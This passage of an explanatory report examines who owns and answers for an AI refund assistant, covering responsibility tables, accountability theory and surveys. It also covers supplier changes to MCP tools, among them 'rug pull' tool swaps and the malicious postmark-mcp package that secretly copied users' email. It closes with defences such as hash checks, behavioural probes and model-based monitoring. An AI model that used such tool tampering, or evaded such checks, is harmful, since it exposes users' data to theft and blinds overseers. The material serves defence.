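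Colleagues may be slow to question a permission that security staff have widened, because security staff usually restrict permissions. Suppose security operations is investigating a group of fraudsters and wants a detection tool to read customers' payment histories. An analyst grants access to the account the tool runs under. The refund assistant uses the same account, so its order search can now return any customer's payment history. In *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, 43% of organisations ran agents on shared service accounts. Almost three-quarters of respondents said agents often received more access than necessary.

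When a security operations analyst changes an assistant's access during an investigation, the change-maker rule makes security operations accountable for the assistant's behaviour, even though the analyst has never read its prompt. The platform rule does not cover the change, because it was made in the access-management system and not in the release pipeline. The change seems acceptable under the layer rule, because the analyst acted within the team's own layer. The single-owner rule works only if security operations has to tell the owner about the change. Investigators who want to keep the inquiry quiet can report that the assistant's access has changed without explaining why. Another team should then monitor how the assistant uses the new access, because security operations would otherwise be monitoring its own decision.

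The single-owner rule works worst when the owner has left the company. If the head of customer service who signed the approval leaves in March and a developer edits the prompt in June, the record names somebody who no longer works there. The change-maker rule has the same weakness because developers leave too, whereas a team outlasts its members. The retailer can get some of a team's durability by attaching ownership to the post as well as the person, and by making the approval lapse unless a successor signs for it within, say, ten working days. The successor should read the baseline and its assumptions before signing.

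Abandoned systems appear to be widespread. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of organisations had been running AI agents they did not know about, and many of these agents had outlived their intended use. The security company Token Security commissioned the survey of 418 IT and security professionals, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. BriefGlance's *AI Agent 'Retirement Debt' Threatens Enterprise Security, CSA Survey Finds* reports that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

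Only the single-owner rule requires someone to look at the combined effect of changes, but the owner still needs the people who make changes to report them, the platform team to block unapproved ones, and each team to monitor the parts it understands. The retailer can use the single-owner rule to decide who is accountable for the approval, and the other three to divide the work.

### Building the responsibility table

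Many organisations divide work with a RACI chart, which lists tasks down the side and people or teams along the top. Each letter stands for a kind of involvement:

- Responsible: does the work.
- Accountable: answers for the result. Each task should have exactly one such person.
- Consulted: gives advice before the decision.
- Informed: hears about the decision afterwards.

The developers would be responsible for a change to a safety instruction in the prompt, and the head of customer service would be accountable for it. The developers would consult the platform team, which knows the refund limit, and security operations, which knows how fraudsters behave. They would also inform the customer service staff, who might otherwise not know why the assistant was passing them fewer cases.

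A plain RACI chart leaves out some of what the retailer needs. Consulting a team does not give it the power to block a change, and none of the letters shows who can stop the system. "Responsible" can cover both making a change and checking it, so the developers might end up approving their own edit. The retailer's table therefore replaces the letters with separate columns for making a change, checking it, blocking it and stopping the system.

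Published responsibility matrices are only a starting point for dividing ownership. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides a grid of stakeholders and life-cycle stages but leaves the cells blank, because the right entries depend on the system. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) fills in some of them. Model developers and independent auditors test the system before release, while operators and governance teams watch for drift afterwards. Developers therefore have to give the teams watching for drift a list of the assumptions behind the tests. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* names nine duties that need an owner, from model design to notifying regulators. These include approving deployment but not renewing that approval after a change.

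In the table below, the owner is the head of customer service, and the reviewer is a member of the risk function who runs the safety gate.

| Type of change | Makes it | Must know | Re-approves | Monitors | Can stop the system | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting or tone | Developers | Platform team, on release | Nobody, if the regression test passes | Developers | Any of the three teams | Owner |
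| Safety instruction in the prompt | Developers | Platform team and security operations, beforehand | Owner and reviewer | Security operations | Any of the three teams | Owner |
| New model | Developers | Platform team and security operations, beforehand | Owner and reviewer | Security operations | Any of the three teams | Owner |
| Refund limit | Platform team | Developers and security operations, beforehand | Owner and reviewer | Security operations | Any of the three teams | Owner |
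| Filter loosened in an emergency | Platform team | Owner or deputy, beforehand; other teams, the same day | Owner or deputy for 24 hours, then owner and reviewer | Security operations | Any of the three teams | Owner |
| Access to customer data | Security operations | Developers and platform team, beforehand | Owner and reviewer | Platform team | Any of the three teams | Owner |
| Tool updated by a supplier | Supplier | Platform team, which tells the others | Owner and reviewer, if it needs a full review | Platform team | Any of the three teams | Owner |
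| Warehouse procedure | Warehouse manager | Developers, beforehand | Owner and reviewer | Customer service staff | Any of the three teams | Owner |

The last two columns are the same in every row so that nobody has to look anything up in a crisis. For example, an engineer who sees strange refunds can stop the assistant without first working out what kind of change caused them.

The owner can withdraw the approval alone but needs the reviewer's agreement to renew it. The head of customer service wanted the assistant, and quicker refunds reduce the complaints that reach the department, so version 13 would have looked attractive to them. The reviewer gains nothing from shorter waits and has the list of assumptions at hand.

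If the retailer had used this table, the developer would have told the platform team about version 13 before release. The platform team was planning to raise the limit, so it could have objected that the developer's reasoning depended on the limit staying at $50. If the platform team had missed this, the reviewer would still have received both proposals. With the table, three people or teams have a chance to notice the problem, but each has its own task and cannot assume that another will do it.

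People interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommended adding AI-specific checkpoints to an organisation's existing risk and security controls, particularly if money is short. The retailer could add the columns to the form its staff already fill in for software changes, without creating a new department.

### When ownership is fair

It is fair to blame the owner named in the last column only if that person knows about the change, has the authority to block or reverse it, and has the time and budget to use that authority. Work on government and work on automation both show what happens when these conditions are not met.

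The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole. Thompson argues that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to look at what each person caused and what each did willingly.

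Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, holds a person responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped to cause it, by acting or failing to act, and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The test of cause alone would make many people responsible. At the retailer, they would include the developer, the platform team and perhaps a manager who never asked the two to talk. The developer might protest that, with so many complaints about waiting, a colleague would have made the same edit anyway. Thompson rejects this excuse because everyone in the organisation could use it, and then nobody would be responsible.

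Ignorance is a better excuse, but not if it is deliberate or negligent. Thompson holds executives responsible for a subordinate's mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they did not foresee the particular one. The head of customer service may never have heard of version 13 but did know that customers were complaining and that developers could edit the prompt. An owner who asked to be notified of such edits and wasn't can plead ignorance more convincingly than one who never asked.

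The test of compulsion is why accountable people need authority. According to Thompson, officials who say they had no choice usually mean they did not choose the options in front of them, and it is fair to judge them only by the alternatives they realistically had. If the head of customer service could not hold back a release but could have complained to the chief executive, it is fair to criticize them only for not complaining. IBM's survey suggests that many managers are in this position. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and 70% of the executives said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track.

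An owner with enough knowledge and authority may still lack the time to review changes. Suppose the head of customer service owns ten assistants, each with six changes a week. Spending 15 minutes on each change notice would take 15 hours a week, and most of the notices would concern greetings and reply lengths. If only one change in ten needs a full review, and each review takes an hour, the work falls to six hours. An owner who cannot spare six hours needs fewer assistants or a deputy with the same powers.

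Thompson proposes giving named people the job of watching how the organisation works and correcting its structure before the next failure. Looking only for those who designed the old structure often fails, because some have left, some lacked the power to change it and others did not know of the defect. The new overseers should be independent and well informed, but these qualities can conflict because people learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. The retailer's reviewer will face this tension after a few years of working with the developers. Thompson acknowledges the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more of them, though with more precise duties.

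If an organisation neglects these conditions, the blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

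One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Other valves had been shut since a test two days before, and no indicator in the control room showed it. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known about the clogged filters that began the accident and had kept the plant running. In Elish's account, the operators knew something was wrong but lacked "sufficient information or authority" to fix it.

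The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, has more in common with the refund assistant. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One pushed the control stick forward while the other pulled his back, and neither could tell from the controls what the other was doing. Elish adds that regulators had certified the autopilot as software, although in flight it worked together with people and hardware. No certification covered that interaction, where the accident began. A safety gate that approves prompts and refund limits separately also leaves their interaction unchecked.

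In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car was a Volvo whose own automatic braking did not operate while Uber's software was driving. Investigators expected that this braking would otherwise have stopped the car in time. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The equivalent at the retailer would be an employee who was told to watch refunds but hadn't heard about the new limit.

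Elish does not think that moral crumple zones form after every accident. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and both the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine or its maker, not the technicians. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had worked out the cause. Elish expects moral crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, which is a good reason for a company not to name a culprit in its first statement. Her article is about public perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, not legal liability.

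### Who owns AI systems in practice

There is plenty of survey evidence on ownership, but little of it is strong. Companies that sell AI controls paid for much of it, and nearly all of it records what managers or technical staff say about their own organisations.

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey on AI agent access received 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, a security company, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. When asked which team was mainly in charge of agents' identity and access, 28% of respondents named security, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% identity management specialists. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports the answers to another question from the survey, about who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Security or IT was the answer for 28%, development or engineering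 for 25%, and business or product owners for 18%, while 15% were unsure. Neither question produced a majority for any one team. The survey did not include business managers, who might have answered differently.

Two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, surveyed 118 financial firms without a commercial sponsor for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms already using AI, 84% had an accountable person for their AI framework, or general approach to AI. Ownership of particular uses was much less clear. Executives were accountable in 72% of firms, developers and data scientists in 64% and business users in 57%, and most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. Ownership may be looser elsewhere because these firms are closely supervised. The regulators have since run another survey, the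 Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

A named owner may not know what the role involves. In February and March 2026, the software company Ivanti surveyed 1,500 IT professionals in six countries for *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026). While 85% said that every AI agent and workflow had an accountable owner, only 42% said that accountability was clear. The 85% figure is doubtful because Ivanti's press release (2026) describes it as the share with AI policies or oversight mechanisms, a much weaker claim. Larridin, which sells software for measuring companies' use of AI, surveyed over 350 senior leaders at large companies. According to the headline of SalesTechStar's *New Study Shows C-Suite Leaders Highly Confident in AI ROI*, 58% reported no clear ownership of AI. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them reveals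 little about which is more accurate.

None of these surveys compared how often approvals lapse or systems fail under different ownership rules. IBM's 25% figure comes closest, but it comes from a comparison of built-in controls with manual governance, not of different kinds of owners. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* lists how teams negotiate responsibility after a failure as an open research question. The case for a single owner therefore rests mainly on argument and on experience with older technologies.

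### Scapegoats and missing owners

The developer of version 13 and executives might both welcome a single owner because they would have somebody else to blame, and executives might appoint a junior manager who cannot refuse a release. The objection that the owner becomes a scapegoat is sound wherever the owner lacks knowledge, authority or time, and a prospective owner should refuse to sign until they have all three. The records then offer some protection. If the platform team raises the limit without telling anyone, the owner still has to explain the loss, but the missing notice shows that the platform team didn't follow the procedure.

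A senior owner may have the opposite problem of being too protected from blame. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) observes that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, at least in politics, and that the search for other responsible people often ends there. If the head of customer service apologises for the refunds and everyone goes back to work, nobody finds out why the two teams never compared their changes. The owner's duty to answer should include finding that out.

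Three teams sharing ownership can catch more dangerous changes than one team alone, but this depends on each having a duty that it cannot leave to the others. Suppose each team, working independently, has an even chance of spotting a dangerous combination of changes when it looks. If all three look every time, they miss one combination in eight. If each expects the others to look and checks only one change in five, they miss nearly three in four. The British firms with three or more accountable people or bodies may or may not have assigned such duties.

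Holding only the organisation responsible has a similar weakness. Thompson accepts that an organisation should pay compensation and face penalties, but objects to stopping there, because no one is likely to act if everyone or no one is responsible. His example is the official commission on the September 11, 2001 attacks, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Its report used phrases such as "information was not shared", so anyone who wanted to reform the agencies could not tell whose job had to change. If the retailer's report on the lost refunds cited only poor communication between teams, the next developer and the next platform engineer would have no reason to act differently.

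## When a supplier or tool publisher makes the change

Under the retailer's responsibility table, the platform team tells everyone else when a supplier updates a tool. But the team can pass on only what it knows, and a supplier may change a tool without telling anybody. Suppose an outside company provides the assistant's email tool, the order search uses a courier's tracking service, and the retailer rents its model. Any of these companies can make the approval lapse without changing any files at the retailer.

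### How a tool changes behind its name

An application that uses an MCP server gets the tool definitions from that server, which also runs the tools' code. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, explain that applications often remember an approval by the tool's name and typically do not check the full definition again before each call. A tool can therefore change in several places while its name stays the same:

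- **Hosted code.** A supplier that runs the server itself can replace the code at any time.
- **The definition.** The server can send a new description, which the model reads as part of its input.
- **A published package.** If the retailer runs the server from a downloaded package, new code arrives with the next update. This happens automatically if the settings ask for the latest version.
- **Something underneath.** The tool may depend on a software library or an outside service that changes without the supplier noticing.
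- **The address.** A public directory entry can start pointing to a different computer.

Security researchers call a malicious change after approval a "rug pull". In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a wallpaper tool has permission to use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, its publisher changes the code so that it also uploads financial documents, but keeps the version number at 1.0 to avoid a new approval. *ChainWatch* (2026) notes that MCP gives applications no built-in way to detect a changed definition. MCP also doesn't require a log of tool calls, so investigators may have no record to consult. The problem is older than MCP. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 add-ons for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which found that developers could change the code behind an add-on after Amazon approved it.

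### Changes to a rented model

Model providers commonly offer a model under both a general name, which points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, and a dated name, which points to one fixed version. If the retailer uses the general name, the provider can switch the assistant to a new model while the prompt stays at version 12. The retailer's rules require a full review for a new model, but nobody at the retailer has made a change that would trigger one.

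A dated model name is safer, but the provider still controls the software around the model. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) lists components that can alter a model's behaviour between the provider and the user, including safety filters and compression that makes the model cheaper to run. Buyers can test for unannounced changes. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions one method, Model Equality Testing, which checks statistically whether a service still runs the model the buyer trusts. Comparing single replies would not work, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

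When the provider retires a dated version, the retailer knows in advance but cannot refuse the change. If the provider gives 60 days' notice and a full review takes six weeks, the developers have only 18 days to choose a replacement and adjust the prompt. The retailer should record any announced retirement date in the baseline record and start looking for a replacement early. If no replacement passes review in time, the owner should pass the assistant's chats to staff instead of using an untested model.

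### How often tools change

Four studies from 2026 measured changes to MCP tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) and *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) used the official MCP registry, a public directory in which anyone can list a server. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared published versions of the tools. Chen and colleagues (2026) called working tools repeatedly to see whether their answers changed.

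| Study | What it followed | What changed | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 8,900 servers with more than one registered version | 40.6% changed silently, and 4.2% moved to a different host | What the tools did |
| Bharti | 19,099 servers over 88.6 days | About 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions within 30 days | What the tools did |
| Liu and colleagues | 515 servers with 9,273 past versions | 54.6% of the initial tools: 32.5% modified, 22.1% deprecated | How many changes affected safety |
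| Chen and colleagues | 59 tools on 16 servers over eleven weeks | Answers from 7 tools, with no change in the recorded server version | Side effects that leave the answers unchanged |

Kraishan's percentages look much higher than Bharti's partly because they exclude servers with only one version. The 4,547 servers with any change make up 21% of the whole registry. Kraishan calls a change "silent" when every identifier stays the same but the description or destination changes. Many of these were rewritten descriptions, which may be harmless. The 370 servers that moved to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan expects most were routine migrations, but an application that uses the server receives no notice and has no way to distinguish a migration from a takeover.

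Most changes come from a minority of servers. On a typical day, 1.47% of the entries in Bharti's data changed. If each change had hit a random server, about 36% of servers would have changed within 30 days (1 − 0.9853³⁰), three times the share that did. Three-quarters never changed, while the 5% that changed most often produced 61% of the changes. Rechecking only the servers with a history of changes is still risky. At a 5% budget, it would have caught only about a fifth of the existing servers whose descriptions later changed, and none of the new arrivals. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its content hash changes, and rechecking everything at regular intervals.

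Neither registry study is evidence that a tool's behaviour is stable. The description that Bharti tracked is a summary of at most 100 characters. The registry does not store the tool definitions that the model reads, so a supplier could rewrite every tool on a server without changing the server's entry.

The figure from Liu and colleagues concerns the tools themselves, but it compares each server's early tools with its latest version, so it is not a monthly or yearly rate, and it includes improvements. Even so, a buyer who knew of it would find it hard to argue that a change to a tool was unforeseeable.

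Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour. They recorded each tool's answers to a fixed set of requests, then repeated the requests eleven times. Seven tools changed. Three were weather tools with new data. A tool that recommends Amazon documentation gave slightly different answers after a day and completely different ones by day 55. The other three changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same version numbers, because the servers relied on a library whose version wasn't fixed, and a newer release of it worded its error messages differently. The researchers found no evidence of malice, but a buyer who checked only the version numbers would have missed all seven changes.

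### What a changed tool does to an agent

Even an improvement to a tool's description can make an agent's results worse. In one task, Liu and colleagues asked an agent to find train tickets from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original description, the agent searched by city and found all the trains. A new description explained how to look up station codes, so the agent searched for trains between just two stations and missed the rest, even though nobody had edited its instructions.

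To measure such effects, Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tools on 123 servers, with changes that imitated real updates and were meant to preserve the tools' functions. Agents then attempted 201 tasks, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. After five rounds of changes, average scores had fallen by 13.7% for GPT-5.4, 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores measure task success, not safety, and newer models may be less affected.

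A smaller test used real past versions of 50 servers. The three models scored between 4.1% and 12.3% lower on the past versions than on the current ones. This supports the idea that results from one version may not hold for another. It doesn't show that updates generally make agents worse, since the models did better with the newer versions here. The retailer has reason to rerun the staged conversations when a tool changes, whether the change improves or worsens the agent's performance.

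### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. The code for its official MCP server is public on GitHub. In September 2025, somebody copied this code and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark says it was not involved and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident.

The first fifteen versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that made the publisher's address a hidden recipient of every email. The AI application still asked the tool to send a message, the message arrived, and the tool reported success. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, says its software flagged the new version. The publisher did not reply when Koi contacted them, and deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed continued to forward users' email.

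The scale of the harm is uncertain. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, while The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads. The Hacker News also reports that the publisher uploaded the package on September 15 and released version 1.0.16 on September 17. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the package became malicious in that version. The entry is dated September 26, nine days after the release. If The Hacker News's dates are right, users had two days to judge the package before it became malicious, whereas Koi's account implies months of reliable service.

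### What each party owed

The publisher is most to blame, because it secretly copied other people's email. Even an honest publisher owes users a description of each change, a new version number and a way to stay on the old version. But users had no contract with this publisher, and it did not answer questions, so blaming it was unlikely to get anyone compensated.

The registry's duty is harder to define. Nobody can reasonably expect npm to read every line of every release, and Postmark had not claimed the name. But a registry can make it harder for strangers to use a company's name, remove malicious packages quickly and warn people who have already installed them. Warnings matter most, because deleting a package from the registry doesn't protect people who already have it. For the official MCP registry, Kraishan proposes storing tool definitions with each version, asking users to consent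 again when a server moves to a different host, and publishing a machine-readable comparison of versions. Impersonation has continued on npm. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package that imitated an official MCP server for the Postgres database and ran hidden code as soon as a developer installed it.

The developers who installed postmark-mcp could have checked whether Postmark's documentation mentioned it. Woollacott's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* passes on advice to use official repositories, review the source code and check what changes in every update. Anyone who compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have seen the extra line at once. But few developers will read every update to every package, and it is wasteful for ten teams to inspect the same one. At the retailer, developers should request a tool from the platform team, which should inspect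 it once and keep a list of approved versions. A developer who bypasses the list takes on more of the blame.

Security operations can monitor only the tools it knows about, and Koi says that MCP servers are often missing from company inventories. The extra address appeared in email logs, so an alert for unknown recipients could have caught the hidden copies. Blocking connections to unfamiliar websites probably would not have stopped them, because they went through the same email service as the genuine messages. Once the news broke, security operations had to remove the package, search the logs, and replace any passwords or access keys that people had sent by email.

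If this had happened at the retailer, the head of customer service would have had to explain why an unapproved package could read customers' email. That would be fair only if the owner had a list of approved tools and the authority to enforce it.

### The buyer's choices

A buyer can reduce its exposure to supplier changes in six main ways, none of which is enough alone.

| Choice | What it helps with | What it leaves uncovered | In the postmark-mcp case |
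|---|---|---|---|
| Pin an exact version | Unwanted updates to code the buyer runs | Hosted code and outside services | Protects users pinned to 1.0.15 or earlier |
| Host a copy | Replacement or deletion of the original | Outside services, and faults already in the copy | Protects users who copied 1.0.15 or earlier |
| Require signed definitions | Impostors and altered definitions | New code behind an unchanged definition | Could expose a package that Postmark had not signed |
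| Send test requests (probes) | Changed answers | Side effects and untested requests | Finds nothing, because the answers stayed the same |
| Require notice of changes | Changes the supplier knows about and admits | Dishonest suppliers and changes further up the chain | No contract existed |
| Reserve audit rights | Poor practices and undisclosed changes | Anything between audits | No contract existed |

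**Pinning** means telling the software to use one exact version. The buyer must also pin the libraries that a tool depends on, as the reinstalled tools in Chen and colleagues' study show. The retailer cannot pin a hosted tool's code, but it can record the server's address and the hash of the tool definition, and block the tool if either changes. Pinning also delays security fixes, so the platform team should test each new version promptly and then move the pin.

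**Hosting a copy** lets the retailer control when the code changes, but the retailer must then maintain it. The services the code relies on can still change. The documentation tool's answers changed completely while its recorded version stayed the same, and Chen and colleagues traced the change to the service it consulted. Similarly, the retailer could run its own copy of the order search and still receive different data from the courier. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, a company can keep the exact model it tested, but it has to run the model and its safety filters itself.

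Bhatt and colleagues propose **signed definitions**. The supplier signs each definition with a secret cryptographic key, and the buyer's application checks the signature with a matching public key. The application also stores the hash of the approved definition. If the supplier issues a new version, or the content changes under the same version number, the application asks for approval again. This would expose an impostor or an altered description, but it would not stop a dishonest supplier who changed only the code, as in the wallpaper example, because the signature on the old definition would still be valid. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the tool's technical interface, but a tool can keep the same inputs and outputs while doing something extra in between.

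**Behavioural probes** compare a tool's current answers with those it gave when the buyer approved it. ProbeID, a system built by Chen and colleagues, records answers to up to 512 requests per tool, ignores details that always change (such as timestamps), and blocks the tool if the new answers differ too much. To test it, they replaced tools on four servers with altered versions and gave an agent 16 tasks.

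| Altered tools | Calls that returned a wrong value | Tasks affected | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 93 of 1,476 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| With the check | 20 of 1,159 | 9 of 16 | 102 |

The totals cover only calls whose answers the researchers could verify. The check blocked no calls to genuine tools. The agent appeared to complete every task in all the runs, so a buyer who looked only at completed tasks would have noticed nothing. All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose probes never triggered the altered behaviour. One of these tools worked on a table of numbers that the agent had created earlier, but the probes referred to tables that did not exist, so its genuine and altered versions returned the same error message.

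If a tool normally gives the same answer to the same request, and now behaves differently for a share *s* of requests, the chance that at least one of *m* random probes reveals it is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

With 32 probes, the retailer has about an 81% chance of detecting a change that affects one request in 20, but only about 12% for one in 250. Random probes are a poor way to find rare faults, so the platform team should add requests that matter for safety, such as a refund request for an order the customer never returned. The team should probe only tools that read information or a test copy, since probing the live refund tool would pay out real money.

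**Notice clauses** oblige the supplier to announce changes before making them. A useful clause would cover changes to the tool definition, the code, the server's address, the data the tool sends elsewhere and the supplier's own suppliers. It might require 30 days' notice, or less for urgent security fixes, and oblige the supplier to keep the old version available until the retailer has finished its review. Notices should go to a mailbox the platform team reads every day rather than to the manager who signed the contract.

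A supplier can announce only the changes it knows about, and it may not recognise which ones matter. The courier might see no reason to mention that "returned" now means "collected". The retailer can help by telling each supplier about the assumptions that concern its service. Large model providers are unlikely to negotiate individual terms with a small retailer, which may have to accept whatever notice the standard terms provide.

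**Audit rights** let the buyer inspect a supplier's records or send an independent expert to do so. An auditor can find out whether the supplier tests its updates and whether it has made unannounced changes. But a supplier can pass an audit and release a harmful update a month later. The supplier may also have no right to show the auditor its own suppliers' records.

Limits that the retailer enforces in its own software apply regardless of what the supplier does. If the retailer's payment software enforces the $50 refund limit, no update to an outside tool can raise it. The retailer could also route outgoing email through its own program that rejects any recipient except the customer named on the order. That would have blocked the hidden copies from postmark-mcp even if every other precaution had failed.

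The controls should depend on what each tool can do. The platform team could run a pinned copy of the email tool and restrict its recipients. The team cannot copy the courier's tracking service, so it could combine probes with a notice clause and send doubtful cases to staff. A supplier's change goes through the same classes of review as a change by the retailer's own developers.

### Why a contract does not replace checking

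A contract can make a supplier pay for harm that its changes cause. Suppose an update to the order search leads the assistant to issue $2,000 a day in wrong refunds, and the retailer loses $60,000 before noticing after 30 days. If the contract caps compensation at a year's fees of $12,000, the supplier pays a fifth of the loss. Even without a cap, compensation arrives long after the event and cannot undo the leak of a customer's address.

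The retailer keeps the duty to check because nobody else can do it. Neumann and Singh point out that each company in an AI supply chain can usually see and control only its own part. In their example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. The software retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines, an outside AI service classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. Neumann and Singh call such cumulative effects a "cascade" and argue that auditors should examine how the parts interact. Their paper argues from illustrations and does not measure how often cascades cause harm.

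The email supplier does not know what is in version 12, and the model provider does not know about the warehouse. Only the retailer has the claim, the 250 staged conversations and the list of assumptions, so only the retailer can judge whether a supplier's change undermines them. The law can require companies to put their cooperation in writing, as the EU's AI Act does for makers of high-risk systems and many of their suppliers, but a supplier can hand over every document without having tested the retailer's assistant.

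It would be unfair to blame the buyer for every change it missed. A supplier that breaks a promise to give notice is at fault, and a small company cannot inspect a model provider's computers. But the retailer can reasonably keep a list of its suppliers, pin the versions it can, test for changes where it cannot, and read the notices it receives. If it does none of this because the contract makes the supplier responsible, the supplier may owe it money, but the retailer still has to explain to its customers why it wasn't checking.

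## Detecting a lapsed approval in operation and stopping the system

A retailer can find out whether its approval still holds by comparing the running configuration with the approved baseline, testing how the assistant behaves, or checking again just before each refund goes out. Each check catches changes that the others miss.

| Event | Configuration comparison | Live testing | Recheck before payment |
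|---|---|---|---|
| A developer puts version 13 live without a review | Detects it within minutes | Detects it after some wrong refunds | Blocks refunds, if the payment software checks the prompt's hash |
| A model provider changes the software around a fixed model version | Misses it | May detect it | Misses it |
| The warehouse starts marking orders "returned" on collection | Misses it | Misses it, if testers trust the order record | Misses it, unless somebody logs the new procedure |
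| Staff approve a refund, then find that the returned box is empty | Misses it | Usually misses it | Blocks the refund, if staff update the order |

### Comparing the running system with the baseline

The least demanding check is for software to hash the live prompt, tool definitions and settings every few minutes and compare the results with the approved hashes. *KYA* (2026), a design for keeping track of agents, does this for 18 fields of an agent's definition. In its example, an unreviewed prompt edit changes the hash for the first time on day 18, and the operator gets an alert.

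The software has to read these items from the running system. If it reads the files the developers meant to release, it will report a match even when a server is still running something else. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) therefore compares two lists of hashes, one for the declared configuration and one for the configuration observed at runtime. It separates this comparison from judging the system's answers, because a changed system can still give answers that pass.

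A match shows only that the recorded items are the same. *KYA* acknowledges that its comparison misses changes in the model provider's behaviour, in the data that tools return and in the documents an agent consults. Some settings are also hidden from the buyer. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes a prototype that audits agents made by office staff without engineering training, and reports "unknown" instead of a pass when it cannot inspect something. The retailer should also report the code behind the courier's tracking service as "unknown", and aim more of its live tests at that service.

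### Testing live behaviour

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a routine for handling model updates. The team sets an acceptable failure limit for each risk category beforehand, runs every test several times because a model's answers vary, and compares the results with those limits. If a category exceeds its limit, the team adapts the prompt or switches to a fallback, then validates the system again. The retailer could run its 250 staged conversations this way every night on a test copy of the live system. Staged tests miss problems the testers did not anticipate, so somebody also has to review real conversations.

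Suppose the assistant makes a serious mistake, such as refusing a valid claim, in 0.2% of its 2,000 daily conversations, and an unnoticed change raises the rate to 1.5%. Failures rise from 4 a day to 30, which is 26 extra. If customers write at an even rate, a change made at 5 p.m. and discovered at 9 the next morning causes about 17 extra failures. A faulty update to Grok stayed live for roughly the same 16 hours in July 2025. Over four days, which is how long the length limit stayed in Claude Code's prompt, the change would cause 104 extra failures.

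A single failure in a random sample of conversations is weak evidence of such a change. By the same formula as for random probes of a tool, a sample of 100 conversations has a 78% chance of containing at least one failure after the change. But the chance is already 18% before the change, so in a normal month the retailer would find a failure on five or six days. Requiring more failures before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but it also delays detection of a real change unless staff read more conversations.

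| Conversations read per day | Alarm if failures reach | Chance of an alarm on a day before the change | Chance on a day after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 18% | 78% |
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 44% |
| 400 | 4 | 1% | 85% |

With 100 conversations read each day and an alarm at two failures, detection takes a little over two days on average, and nearly 60 extra failures occur in that time. Reading 400 a day works much better, but at a minute each it takes almost seven hours.

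Software can do some of this reading. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its research models in stages. Simple detectors check all output and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A retailer could similarly have a language model screen all 2,000 conversations and staff read the ones it flags. As Levy and Berger point out, however, a model that checks other models can drift in the same way, so it needs its own baseline and tests.

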